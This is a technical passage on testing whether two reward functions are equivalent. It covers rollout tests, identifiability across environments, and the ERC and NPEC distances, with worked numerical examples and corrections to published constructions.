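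In the original environment, the two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the verdict is correct if that is what equivalence means. If equivalence means the same policy ordering, the verdict is wrong even while A is available, because the rewards rank going to B and going to C differently. This difference can matter even if the environment doesn't change, because an agent that never discovers A during training will settle on C.

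The test misses the disagreement because a policy that always goes to A never produces an episode containing B or C. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box can predict behaviour only on the transitions it visits during testing. They saw a related failure in rewards learned by an adversarial method. The policy trained alongside the reward did reasonably well, but policies trained from scratch on the same reward did badly.

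### An agent that can slip

A second kind of false positive involves outcomes that the agent cannot reach in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues construct two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy. If the agent is likely to slip sideways, the optimal policy under Cliff is to leave the middle row and move along the top, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4. A rollout test without slipping would therefore judge the two rewards equivalent, although their EPIC distance is 0.27.

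An example with a single choice shows the effect. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 under both reward functions. A risky action leads to state g, or to state b if the agent slips, which happens with probability p. Both reward functions give 1 at g, but R₁ gives 0 at b and R₂ gives −4. The episode then ends. The risky action has expected reward 1 − p under R₁ and (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p under R₂.

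| Slip probability p | Risky action, R₁ | Risky action, R₂ | Best under R₁ | Best under R₂ | Loss under R₂ from training on R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | risky | risky | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | risky | risky | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | risky | safe | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | risky | safe | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2 | safe | safe | 0 |

The best action changes to safe at p = 0.1 under R₂ but only at p = 0.5 under R₁. At p = 0.2, an agent trained on R₁ takes the risky action, which is worth 0 under R₂, while the safe action is worth 0.5.

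The pass at p = 0 is correct, because the two rewards differ only on a transition that cannot happen. A policy that takes the risky action with probability q has an expected return of 0.5 + 0.5q under both rewards, so both give the same policy ordering and the same optimal policies.

The pass is wrong only under the strictest definition of equivalence, which allows the rewards to differ only by scaling and shaping. Because the end states must have zero potential, shaping can only subtract the same Φ(start) from all three payments. Turning 1 and 0 into 1 and −4 therefore requires multiplying by 5 and subtracting 4. The safe payment would then be 5 × 0.5 − 4 = −1.5, but R₂ pays 0.5. A tester can accept the pass if they care only about the environment without slipping, but not if they want to use the reward on a slippery floor.

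### What random transitions change

Slipping makes b reachable, so the test detects the difference between R₁ and R₂, but only if p is between 0.1 and 0.5. The transitions are also random at p = 0.05 and p = 0.6, but the test still passes.

Those two verdicts are correct for the policy ordering, since there are only two actions and both rewards prefer the same one. With a third action, the test can get the policy ordering wrong too. Let p be 0.05 and add a hasty action that reaches g with probability 0.85 and b with probability 0.15.

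| Action | Value under R₁ | Value under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Hasty | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The risky action is best under both rewards, so the rollout loss is zero. But R₁ ranks hasty above safe, and R₂ reverses that order. Using R₁ to choose between those two would lose 0.25 under R₂, which is half the 0.5 gap between the best and worst policies.

A distance is sound if, for every pair of policies, a small value guarantees a small loss relative to this range. The rollout loss is not sound, even when both outcomes occur with positive probability under the two gambles.

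Random transitions can also hide differences between reward functions that deterministic ones would reveal. In the earlier example, an action leads to one outcome with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. One function assigns these outcomes rewards of 1 and 0, and the other assigns 0.5 and 2. Both average 0.8, so they pass the test. If the action always led to the first outcome, its reward would be 1 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. Given a safe alternative with a reward of 0.7, the first function would then favor the action and the second would favor the alternative.

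Finally, random transitions add noise to the scores. If transitions are deterministic, one episode from each initial state gives the exact return of a deterministic policy. With p = 0.2, the risky action's return under R₂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to detect a loss of 0.5 most of the time. With 10 episodes, the standard error is 0.63, and there is an 11% chance that the agent never slips, in which case the risky action scores 1 and looks better than the safe one.

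### Equivalent rewards that fail

The test gives a false negative if training on the candidate fails. Shaping can make training fail without changing which policies are optimal. One example uses the small environment and a simple agent that keeps an estimate of each action's value, starting at 0. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and goes left if there is a tie. After each step, it replaces that action's estimate with the reward it received plus 0.9 times the highest estimate in the next state.

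Under R, the agent first goes left and receives 0, so its estimate for left stays at 0. It then learns that leaving the hall is worth 10. In the second episode it goes left again because of the tie, updates the estimate to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and goes left from then on.

The earlier shaped version of R gives −90 for entering the hall and 110 for leaving it. Under this reward, the agent's estimate for left is −90 after the first episode. The agent goes right in the second episode, receives 2 and never tries left again. It loses 7 under R, and the test classifies the rewards as different although they are equivalent by all four notions. One more attempt at the left route would have corrected the estimate to 9. Practical algorithms explore more than this agent, but in a long task an early penalty can still lead them to abandon a good route before they learn what follows the penalty.

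A tester can sometimes tell failed training from a bad reward by using R̂ to score the policy trained on R. If that policy scores higher than π̂, then π̂ is not optimal for R̂, and training has failed. In the example, the left route scores 9 under the shaped reward and the right route scores 2. If π̂ scores higher, the check is inconclusive, because π̂ may still be far from optimal.

Ties between optimal policies also cause problems. If two rewards have the same set of optimal policies, ties cannot cause a loss, because every policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. But behaviour can still differ. If two routes are equally good, one training run may settle on the first and another on the second, even when both use the same reward. A tester who compares actions instead of returns would then wrongly conclude that the rewards are not equivalent.

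If the two rewards share some optimal policies but not all, the test result depends on how training breaks ties. Suppose the left route returns 9 and the right route returns 2 under the reference reward, while both return 9 under the candidate. A policy trained on the candidate passes if it goes left. If it goes right, it returns 7 less than the optimum under the reference and fails. That failure is a false negative if equivalence requires only one shared optimal policy, but it is correct under the three stricter notions.

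### Testing in a changed environment

Since many false positives appear only when the environment changes, an obvious fix is to change the environment during the test. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) learned a reward in one environment, used it to train new policies under different transition probabilities, and measured how well those policies did. Their method greatly outperformed earlier ones on this transfer test.

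Gleave and colleagues used one of the same tasks, in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They placed the wall differently in the training and test versions, so that a policy copied from the training version would run into the wall in the test version. A policy newly trained on a good reward would still reach the goal.

Their results also show how much training can affect a rollout score. In the test maze, policies trained on the true reward had an average return of −6.59 over nine runs. Policies trained on a reward learned from preference comparisons averaged −5.04 under the same true reward. Unless chance variation between runs explains the gap, the policies trained on the true reward fell short of the optimal return by at least 1.55 on average. A tester who took −6.59 as the best possible return would calculate a negative loss for the learned reward.

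A changed environment is useful only if the two rewards produce different policies in it. In the slip example, a second test at p = 0.2 distinguishes R₁ from R₂, but one at p = 0.05 does not. Several papers on inverse reinforcement learning address which environments, and how many, are enough to determine a reward from an expert's behaviour. Their results also apply to testing, because if behaviour in a set of environments determines the reward up to some ambiguity, two rewards that produce the same behaviour in all of them can differ only by that ambiguity.

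### Choosing environments freely

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that depend only on the state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. Two rewards are equivalent in this sense exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive scaling and adding a constant. Each class of equivalent rewards therefore has one member whose lowest value is 0 and whose highest is 1, except the class of constant rewards. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it.

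If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities at will, Amin and Singh's two-stage procedure finds the value of each of d states to within ε on this scale, using only on the order of log(d/ε) environments.

The first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice reveals which has the higher reward. One environment can contain d/2 such pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.

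In the second stage, the agent can no longer leave the best or worst state once it is there. In every other state, it chooses between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. The next environment has a lower p if the agent stays and a higher p if it gambles. The state's value is 1 − p at the p where the agent is indifferent between the two options. The search runs in all states at once. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, it takes 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to narrow every state's value to an interval shorter than 0.01.

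The slip example has the same form. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the safe outcome is worth 0.5 under R₁ and (0.5 + 4)/5 = 0.9 under R₂. The indifference points are 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities at which the best action changed above. A search for R₂'s indifference point would start at p = 0.5 and then try 0.25, where the two rewards lead to different actions.

Experimenters can rarely set transition probabilities at will. For a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. This rule rules out almost as much as the best possible strategy and needs only a logarithmic factor more environments. They tried it on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best estimate from a single maze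 was off by more than 5 on some square.

Varying a maze's walls helps distinguish reward functions because it changes the distances to rewarded squares. An agent that always walks to square x may also value square y, but less. If x is 11 steps away in another maze, y is 4 steps away, and the agent goes to y and stays there, its choice puts a lower bound on the reward at y. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no rewards on other squares, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

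### When two environments are enough

We can infer from an optimal action only that it is at least as good as the others, but we can also infer how much better it is if the policy was trained with an entropy term, because the action probabilities then depend on the size of the advantage. In the small environment with an entropy weight of α = 7, the agent goes left 73% of the time. The log odds, ln(0.73/0.27), are about 1, and multiplying them by α recovers the difference of 7 between the routes.

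Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this to work out exactly what one such policy leaves open. For any function v of the state, the reward

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ τ(s' | s, a) v(s'),

with the sum running over the next states s', has π as its best entropy-regularised policy and v as its value function. One policy therefore leaves one free number for each state.

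A second environment gives a second formula for the same reward, with its own policy and value function. Setting the two equal produces |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ τ₁(s' | s, a) w₁(s') = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ τ₂(s' | s, a) w₂(s')

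can hold for all states and actions only if w₁ or w₂ is constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both.

That condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent one that a computer can check. For each action a, let T₁ and T₂ be its transition matrices in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Each action gives a block with I − γ₁T₁ on the left and I − γ₂T₂ on the right, and these blocks are stacked vertically into one matrix. The policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. That is one less than the number of unknown values, 2|S|, because the constant can't be determined from any policy.

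If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The differences between the first action's transition matrix and each other action's, stacked into one matrix, must have rank |S| − 1. With two states and the actions "stay" and "switch", the difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it has the required rank of 1. The small environment offers a choice only at the start, so the only non-zero row is the difference between landing in the hall and landing in the end state, and the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

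Adding 5 to the reward for both actions at the start doesn't change the optimal policy at any discount factor, because the agent always passes through the start exactly once. In an environment where the agent could return to the start, the extra 5 might make returning worthwhile.

A test based on this approach would train an entropy-regularised policy on each reward in two suitable environments and compare the action probabilities. With exact policies, it would have no false positives for rewards of the form R(s, a). But it would declare R and 100R different, because they lead to different probabilities at the same α. Amin and Singh's procedure ignores scale but needs more environments, because each choice it observes provides only a yes-or-no answer.

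If the reward depends only on the state, a single environment can be enough to determine it up to a constant. Fu and colleagues stated a condition for this, which Cao and colleagues corrected because they found it imprecise about the role of actions. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of linked states connects them. When transitions are deterministic, one entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The small environment fails this condition too, because no transition leads to the start.

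### What more environments cannot settle

Some differences between rewards cannot be detected by any number of tests. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can determine the reward if the state includes a variable that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or a stock price. A bonus for sunny days adds the same expected amount to every policy's return, so it never affects behaviour. This does not matter for testing equivalence as long as the agent cannot influence the variable. But if a trading program grew large enough to move prices, a bonus tied to the price would start to affect its behaviour, and no earlier test could have revealed that bonus.

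A second environment can also differ from the first without making the test more informative. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) characterises all pairs of transition probabilities that give the same optimal actions for every reward of the form R(s, a). In a simple case, every action in every state is 0.1 more likely to lead to a certain state x than in the first environment, and 0.1 less likely to lead to y. This adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the best action stays the same. Two rewards that passed the test in the first environment would therefore also pass it in the second.

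Batra shows that, in any state with at least two actions, some reward that depends on the next state, R(s, a, s'), exposes any change in the transition probabilities. This helps the tester, but dependence on the next state also limits the two-environment results of Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues, which assume that R(s, a) is the same in both environments. The slip example violates this assumption because the average reward for the risky action under R₂ falls from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 0.2.

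The results also assume exact knowledge of the policies, which a tester has to estimate from a finite number of episodes. A tiny error in a matrix's entries can change its rank. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Rolland and colleagues' condition no longer guarantees a transferable reward if only demonstrations are available. The transition probabilities then have to differ by enough, in addition to satisfying the rank condition. A single expert can be sufficient if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one.

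*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that aims to reduce the number of demonstrations. It first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward reliably, then picks the ones that would reduce the remaining uncertainty. Its guaranteed error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In a rollout test, however, the behaviour comes from training rather than from an expert, so each added environment requires another training run for each reward, which may fail.

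## Correlating the returns of sampled episodes

A tester can avoid training by scoring the same recorded episodes under both rewards and checking whether the two lists of returns agree. Gleave and colleagues turned this idea into a distance called Episode Return Correlation (ERC), which they use as a baseline. It has three steps:

1. Collect episodes with some policy, for example one that acts at random.
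2. Calculate the discounted return of each episode under R₁ and under R₂.
3. Take the Pearson distance between the two lists.

ERC takes little compute, because it queries each reward only once per step of an episode and can reuse the same episodes for any number of rewards. Gleave and colleagues used 131,072 episodes. To estimate the sampling error, they repeatedly resampled these episodes with replacement and recalculated the distance. ERC needs complete episodes, so it can't use unconnected transitions. It also can't compare two rewards if either assigns the same return to every episode, because the correlation is then undefined.

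### Scatter plots of returns

Researchers were already making this comparison by eye. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The paper plots each episode's return under the learned reward against its true return, including episodes much better than any demonstration. It rescales the learned returns to the range of the true ones, so only the shape of the plot matters. ERC measures the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns in such a plot.

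The plots predicted training results fairly well. In five of eight Atari games, the learned returns tracked the true ones closely, and policies trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration. The correlation was weaker in the other three. In Hero, the trained policy scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. But in Q\*bert, the policy scored about 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800, because it found a repeatable way to score points that none of the demonstrations contained. A correlation over one set of episodes can fail to predict the score of a policy that behaves differently from all of them.

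### When shaping has no effect

Potential shaping changes the return of an n-step episode by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the Pearson distance, so ERC stays the same if this amount is equal for all episodes. In infinite episodes with γ below 1, the first term vanishes, so ERC stays the same if every episode starts in the same state.

For finite episodes, Gleave and colleagues require a fixed terminal state as well. This is enough if all episodes have the same length. If the lengths differ and γ is below 1, the terminal state's potential must also be zero. In the small environment, the left route reaches the end state in two steps and the right route in one. Suppose the tester stops recording there, and shaping gives the end state a potential of 100 and all other states 0. The left route's return rises from 9 to 9 + 0.81 × 100 = 90, and the right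 route's rises from 2 to 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92. This reverses their order, so the ERC distance between the original and shaped rewards is 1. If the tester also recorded the endless stay in the end state, the returns would go back to 9 and 2.

Cutting off long episodes causes the same problem on a smaller scale. With γ = 0.99, 37% of the last state's potential remains in the return after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. Gleave and colleagues also cite Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who plotted returns over fixed-length segments instead of whole episodes. If the segments start and end in different states, shaping can change the correlation even when every episode starts in the same state.

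### What a distance of zero implies

Suppose the correlation is exactly 1 over all possible trajectories from a single initial state. Then there are constants λ > 0 and b such that

G₂(ξ) = λG₁(ξ) + b

for every trajectory ξ. It follows that J₂(π) = λJ₁(π) + b for every policy, so the two rewards give the same policy ordering.

A stronger conclusion also follows, by an argument that Skalse and colleagues use. Take any state s that the agent can reach, a path ζ of n steps leading to it, and a trajectory ξ that continues from it. The return of the whole is G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ). Putting this into the equation above and rearranging gives

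λG₁(ξ) − G₂(ξ) = (G₂(ζ) − λG₁(ζ) − b)/γⁿ.

The left side depends only on what happens after s, and the right side only on what happened before. Since any path to s can be combined with any continuation, both sides must equal a number that depends on s alone. Call it Φ(s). For a single step from s to s', with ξ' the trajectory from s' onwards,

R₂(s, a, s') = G₂(ξ) − γG₂(ξ') = λR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

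The rewards therefore differ only by scaling and shaping on every transition that can occur. This also holds when there are several initial states, in which case Φ has the same value in all of them. The rewards can still differ in other ways on unreachable transitions, so a distance of zero doesn't establish equivalence in other environments.

The proof covers all possible trajectories, but a sample may omit trajectories needed to show that the rewards are not equivalent. In the earlier three-route example, the left, middle and right routes return 9, 6 and 2 under one reward and 9, 3 and 2 under the other, and the two rewards order policies differently. If each route makes up a third of the episodes, the correlation is 0.89 and the distance is 0.23. If the middle route makes up 1% and the other two share the rest equally, the distance falls to 0.04. If the sample omits the middle route, the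 distance is zero, because two points always lie on a straight line.

The same example shows why ERC uses the Pearson correlation instead of a rank correlation. Both rewards rank the three routes in the same order, so their rank correlation would be 1 even though they order policies differently.

### Random initial states

Many tasks start each episode in a randomly chosen state, so the amount that shaping subtracts from the return varies between episodes. Suppose episodes start in X or Y with equal probability. In either state, the agent takes one of two actions and the episode ends. R₁ gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and R₂ does the reverse. The tester records each action once from each state, then shapes both rewards with Φ(X) = 10 and Φ(Y) = 0.

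| Initial state | Action | Return, R₁ | Return, R₂ | Return, shaped R₁ | Return, shaped R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | first | 1 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| X | second | 0 | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Y | first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before shaping, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. For a general potential c at X, the variance of each shaped list is (c² + 1)/4 and their covariance is (c² − 1)/4, so the correlation is

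ρ = (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), and the distance is 1/√(c² + 1).

At c = 10 the distance is about 0.10, and it approaches zero as c grows. But the best policy under one reward is still the worst under the other. An agent that optimizes R₂ when R₁ is the true reward loses the full difference between the highest and lowest available returns, as it would without shaping. A small ERC distance therefore does not guarantee small relative regret.

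Shaping the two rewards in opposite directions has the reverse effect. Suppose both rewards equal R₁, and one is shaped with a potential of c at X and the other with −c. The distance is now c/√(c² + 1), or 0.995 at c = 10, although the rewards are equivalent. If only one is shaped, the correlation is 1/√(c² + 1), so the distance is 0.67 at c = 10 and approaches 0.71, the value for no correlation, as c grows. This last case could easily arise when a tester compares a designer's shaped reward with the original.

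Gleave and colleagues make the same general point, but their construction contains a mistake. They set Φ(X) = Φ(Y) = c and Φ = 0 everywhere else, and conclude that the distance tends to zero as c grows. If X and Y are the only initial states, this subtracts c from every return and leaves the correlation unchanged. For the construction to work, the potentials of X and Y must differ unless some episodes also start in a third state.

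They then set Φ(X) = c and Φ(Y) = −c and conclude that the distance tends to 1. However, their text applies this potential to both rewards, which sends the distance to zero. For the distance to approach 1, one reward's potential must be c at X and −c at Y, and the other's must be −c at X and c at Y. With these corrections, their conclusion holds. If both rewards start with the first potential and one gradually changes to the second, the distance goes from near zero to near 1, so shaping can produce any value in between.

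### Subtracting the mean return for each initial state

The formula for shaped returns suggests a repair. Let m(s₀) be the mean return of the episodes that start in s₀. If a second reward differs from the first by scaling and shaping, its returns are λG(ξ) − Φ(s₀), and their mean for that initial state is λm(s₀) − Φ(s₀). Subtracting the mean from each return gives

λG(ξ) − Φ(s₀) − [λm(s₀) − Φ(s₀)] = λ[G(ξ) − m(s₀)].

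The potential no longer appears, and the correlation does not depend on λ. In the table, subtracting the means turns the returns under R₁ into 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and those under R₂ into the same numbers with opposite signs, with or without shaping. The distance is therefore 1 for every c. The distance between the two equivalent rewards shaped in opposite directions is 0.

Subtracting the means is also useful for a reason unrelated to shaping. Under almost any reward for reaching a goal, an agent that starts near the goal will usually earn more than one that starts far away. Two rewards can therefore correlate well across episodes just because both give higher returns to episodes that start near the goal, even if they reward different actions after that. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so these differences don't affect which policy is better.

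The adjusted returns from all initial states have to go into a single correlation. Calculating one correlation per state and averaging them would miss differences in scale between the states. Suppose a third reward equals R₁ in X but gives 10 instead of 1 for the first action in Y. Its correlation with R₁ is 1 in each state. But a policy that chooses well only in X and one that chooses well only in Y are equally good under R₁, while the one that chooses well in Y is better under the third reward. The single correlation is 0.77, which gives a distance of 0.34.

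Subtracting the mean return for each initial state requires at least two episodes from that state, since a single episode's return equals the mean and its adjusted return is always zero. If a robot's starting position is drawn from a continuous range, there may be no two episodes with the same start. A tester with a simulator can reset the robot to the same position several times. Otherwise, the tester can fit a function that predicts the return from the initial state and subtract its predictions, but any error in the fit leaves some of the shaping in the adjusted returns.

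### Random transitions

Subtracting the means doesn't help with next-state redistribution, which changes the returns of individual episodes while preserving every policy's expected return. Suppose the agent takes the earlier gamble between states g and b in half of the episodes and a safe action in the other half. The gamble is worth 0.8 on average under both rewards, and the safe action is worth 0.9 under both.

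| Outcome | Share of episodes | Return, first reward | Return, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, g | 40% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, b | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| Safe action | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation is −0.96 and the distance is 0.99, which suggests nearly opposite rewards, but every policy has the same expected return under both. The test therefore gives a false negative for whether the two rewards order policies the same way. Subtracting the initial state's mean return doesn't change the correlation, because there is only one initial state. The distance would still be 0.99 with unlimited episodes.

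When transitions are deterministic, redistribution doesn't change the return of any possible episode. The ERC distance between two nontrivial rewards is then zero exactly when they order policies the same way, provided there is one initial state, every state is reachable, and the sampling covers all possible trajectories. When transitions are random, a distance of zero still guarantees the same ordering, but two rewards with the same ordering can be almost any distance apart.

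Sensitivity to individual outcomes can still be useful if the environment may change. The two rewards in the earlier slip example differ only when the agent slips, and they pass the rollout test at a slip probability of 0.05. If half the episodes use the risky action and half the safe one, the ERC distance is 0.39 because the agent slips in some of the recorded episodes. The distance would be zero if the agent never slipped. The nonzero distance is a false negative for the policy ordering in this environment, but it reveals a difference that would change the best action if slips became more common.

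A tester who cares only about the policy ordering could average the returns of many episodes from the same policy and correlate the averages across policies. Under both rewards in the gamble example, the averages approach 0.8 for always gambling and 0.9 for the safe action. Averaging also removes the problem with initial states, because shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount.

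The sampled policies have to be varied enough. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. So if all states are reachable, and the exact average returns correlate perfectly over |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 policies whose occupancy measures span the set of all occupancy measures, the two rewards order all policies identically. For 10 states with 4 actions each, that is 31 policies. Each policy also needs many episodes, because sampled averages are noisy. In the gamble example, averaging 100 episodes of the gamble under the second reward leaves a standard error of 0.06, more than half the gap of 0.1 between the two actions.

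## Searching for the nearest equivalent reward

ERC requires complete episodes, and shaping distorts it when episodes start in different states. Gleave and colleagues proposed a second baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), which compares rewards transition by transition. It searches all scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the one closest to the other reward, then measures the remaining difference.

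### Building the distance

The tester chooses a coverage distribution, which says how often each transition (s, a, s') counts in the comparison, and a power p of at least 1. The Lᵖ distance between two rewards is

D(R_A, R_B) = (E[|R_A(s, a, s') − R_B(s, a, s')|ᵖ])^(1/p),

where the expectation is over transitions from the coverage distribution. With p = 1 this is the average absolute difference, and with p = 2 it is the root-mean-square difference. R gives 0, 10, 2 and 0 for the four transitions of the small environment, and its first shaped version gives 25, −40, −18 and 0. With equal weights, the L² distance between them is 29.7, although they are equivalent.

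The next step is to search over every reward R that is equivalent to R_A, meaning every λR_A plus shaping with λ > 0:

U(R_A, R_B) = inf D(R, R_B).

The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which the search may approach without reaching. U is 0 for R and its shaped version, because undoing the shaping recovers R exactly.

U still depends on the units of R_B, since multiplying R_B by 100 multiplies U by 100. Letting R_B vary as well, and taking the infimum of the distance over both equivalence classes, gives 0 for every pair of rewards, including opposite ones. This is because every class contains copies of its reward scaled down as far as one likes, so the two classes contain copies that are close to zero and therefore close to each other. For example, the L² distance between 0.001R and −0.001R is 0.01, and with a factor of a millionth it is 0.00001.

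Gleave and colleagues therefore keep R_B fixed and divide by its distance from the zero reward:

NPEC(R_A, R_B) = U(R_A, R_B) / U(0, R_B).

The rewards equivalent to 0 are the pure shaping terms, so the denominator measures how far R_B is from the nearest shaping term. Dividing by it cancels the units. If the denominator is 0, NPEC is defined as 0.

NPEC never exceeds 1. Adding a small positive multiple of R_A to the shaping term closest to R_B gives a reward equivalent to R_A, and shrinking the multiple brings that reward's distance from R_B as close to U(0, R_B) as one likes. Gleave and colleagues also prove that replacing either reward with an equivalent one leaves NPEC unchanged, so it tests for equivalence up to scaling and shaping, the strictest of the four notions.

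For an example with an intermediate NPEC, suppose three actions lead straight from the start to the end state and give 9, 6 and 2 under R_A, but 9, 3 and 2 under R_B. Shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards. With p = 2 and equal weights, the closest version of R_A to R_B is 0.96R_A − 0.77, which gives about 7.87, 4.99 and 1.15 and is 1.41 away from R_B. The closest constant is R_B's mean, 4.67, which is 3.09 away. NPEC is therefore 1.41/3.09, or 0.46.

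### The angle between two rewards

When p = 2, the search has a simple geometric interpretation in which rewards are vectors and the inner product ⟨R, Q⟩ is the expected value of R × Q over the coverage distribution. This inner product defines the length of every reward and the angle between any two nonzero rewards.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave prove in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) that if there are finitely many transitions and all have positive weight, every reward splits in exactly one way into a shaping term and a remainder at right angles to all shaping terms. The remainder is the shortest reward that shaping can produce from the original. At each state, its weighted sum over outgoing transitions equals γ times its weighted sum over incoming ones. In the small environment with equal weights, the remainder of R is 1.93 for entering the hall, 1.74 for leaving it, −1.93 for the direct route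 and −1.74 for staying in the end state. At the hall, for example, the outgoing 1.74 equals 0.9 times the incoming 1.93, up to rounding. The remainder has length 1.84, compared with 5.10 for R.

Let A and B be the remainders of R_A and R_B, with lengths a and b and an angle θ between them. The search can choose any shaping, so it cancels the shaping parts completely. Only the scale λ is left to choose, and the squared distance is

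‖λA − B‖² = λ²a² − 2λab cos θ + b².

If θ is acute, the squared distance is smallest at λ = (b/a) cos θ, where it equals b² sin² θ. If θ is 90° or more, every positive λ gives a distance larger than b, but the distance approaches b as λ shrinks to 0, so the infimum is b. NPEC divides the infimum of the distance by b, so it equals sin θ when θ is acute and 1 otherwise.

The angle θ between the two remainders also gives their Pearson distance. When γ is below 1, adding a constant to a reward is a form of shaping, so the remainders have mean zero and their correlation is cos θ. Their Pearson distance, √((1 − cos θ)/2), is therefore sin(θ/2).

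| Angle | NPEC | Pearson distance of the remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 27° (the three-action example) | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 90° (unrelated) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 180° (opposed) | 1 | 1 |

NPEC gives unrelated and opposed rewards the same score of 1, because the scale must be positive and the closest match the search can find for an opposed reward comes from shrinking it toward zero. Even when the angle between rewards is below 90°, the scores cluster near 1. In a small gridworld, Gleave and colleagues found that one reward's NPEC distances to all the others lay between 0.98 and 1. A tester who gets a score of 1 can repeat the search with −R_A. The new score will be below 1 if the rewards were opposed and still 1 if they were unrelated.

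### When a distance of zero can be trusted

If there are finitely many states and actions, every transition has positive weight, and R_B is not a pure shaping term, then a distance of exactly 0 proves that R_A and R_B are equivalent, for any p. A distance of 0 means that versions of R_A come arbitrarily close to R_B. Because there are finitely many transitions, the limit of these versions, R_B, must also be λR_A plus shaping, with λ positive or zero. If λ were zero, R_B would be pure shaping, which we assumed it is not, so λ is positive and the two rewards are equivalent.

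If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition, the two rewards can differ there by any amount without affecting the score. In the three-action example, reducing the middle action's weight to 1% lowers NPEC from 0.46 to 0.09, and leaving that action out lowers NPEC to 0.

Strictly, "every transition" includes impossible ones, because the definition of equivalence covers them. Covering only the possible ones gives a narrower guarantee, which holds in any environment that adds no new transitions. Jenner and colleagues show that this restriction usually does not make any bonuses safe besides shaping. If it did, a search over shaping alone would miss them. When the tester knows which transitions may occur but not their probabilities, shaping with a bounded potential is still the only bonus that preserves the optimal policies for every reward and every such environment, provided the agent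 might be able to control where it goes. The exact condition is that whenever two different states can follow s, two different actions can lead to them, one to each. Ng and colleagues had assumed that every transition might be possible, including a jump across a maze.

With infinitely many states, a distance of zero can be badly wrong. This example builds on an environment from the same paper. The states are the integers, and the agent starts at 0, chooses left or right, and must then keep moving in that direction. R gives 1 for each step to the right and 0 for each step to the left, so with γ = 0.9 going right returns 10 and going left returns 0. The coverage distribution puts half its weight on each side of 0, halving the weight with each step further out.

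Shaping alone can approximate R. Let the potential be 0 on the left and 10(0.9⁻ⁿ − 1) at position n on the right, up to some position N, after which it stays constant. This potential is bounded for every N, so it is allowed. The shaping gives exactly 1 for each step to the right before N and is off by 0.9⁻ᴺ per step from there on. This per-step error grows with N, but the weight of the affected steps shrinks faster, so the mean squared error is ½ × 0.617ᴺ. The root-mean-square error is 0.006 at N = 20 and tends to 0 as N increases. U(0, R) is therefore 0, so NPEC counts R as trivial and gives it a distance of 0 from −R.

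### Trivial rewards and the order of the arguments

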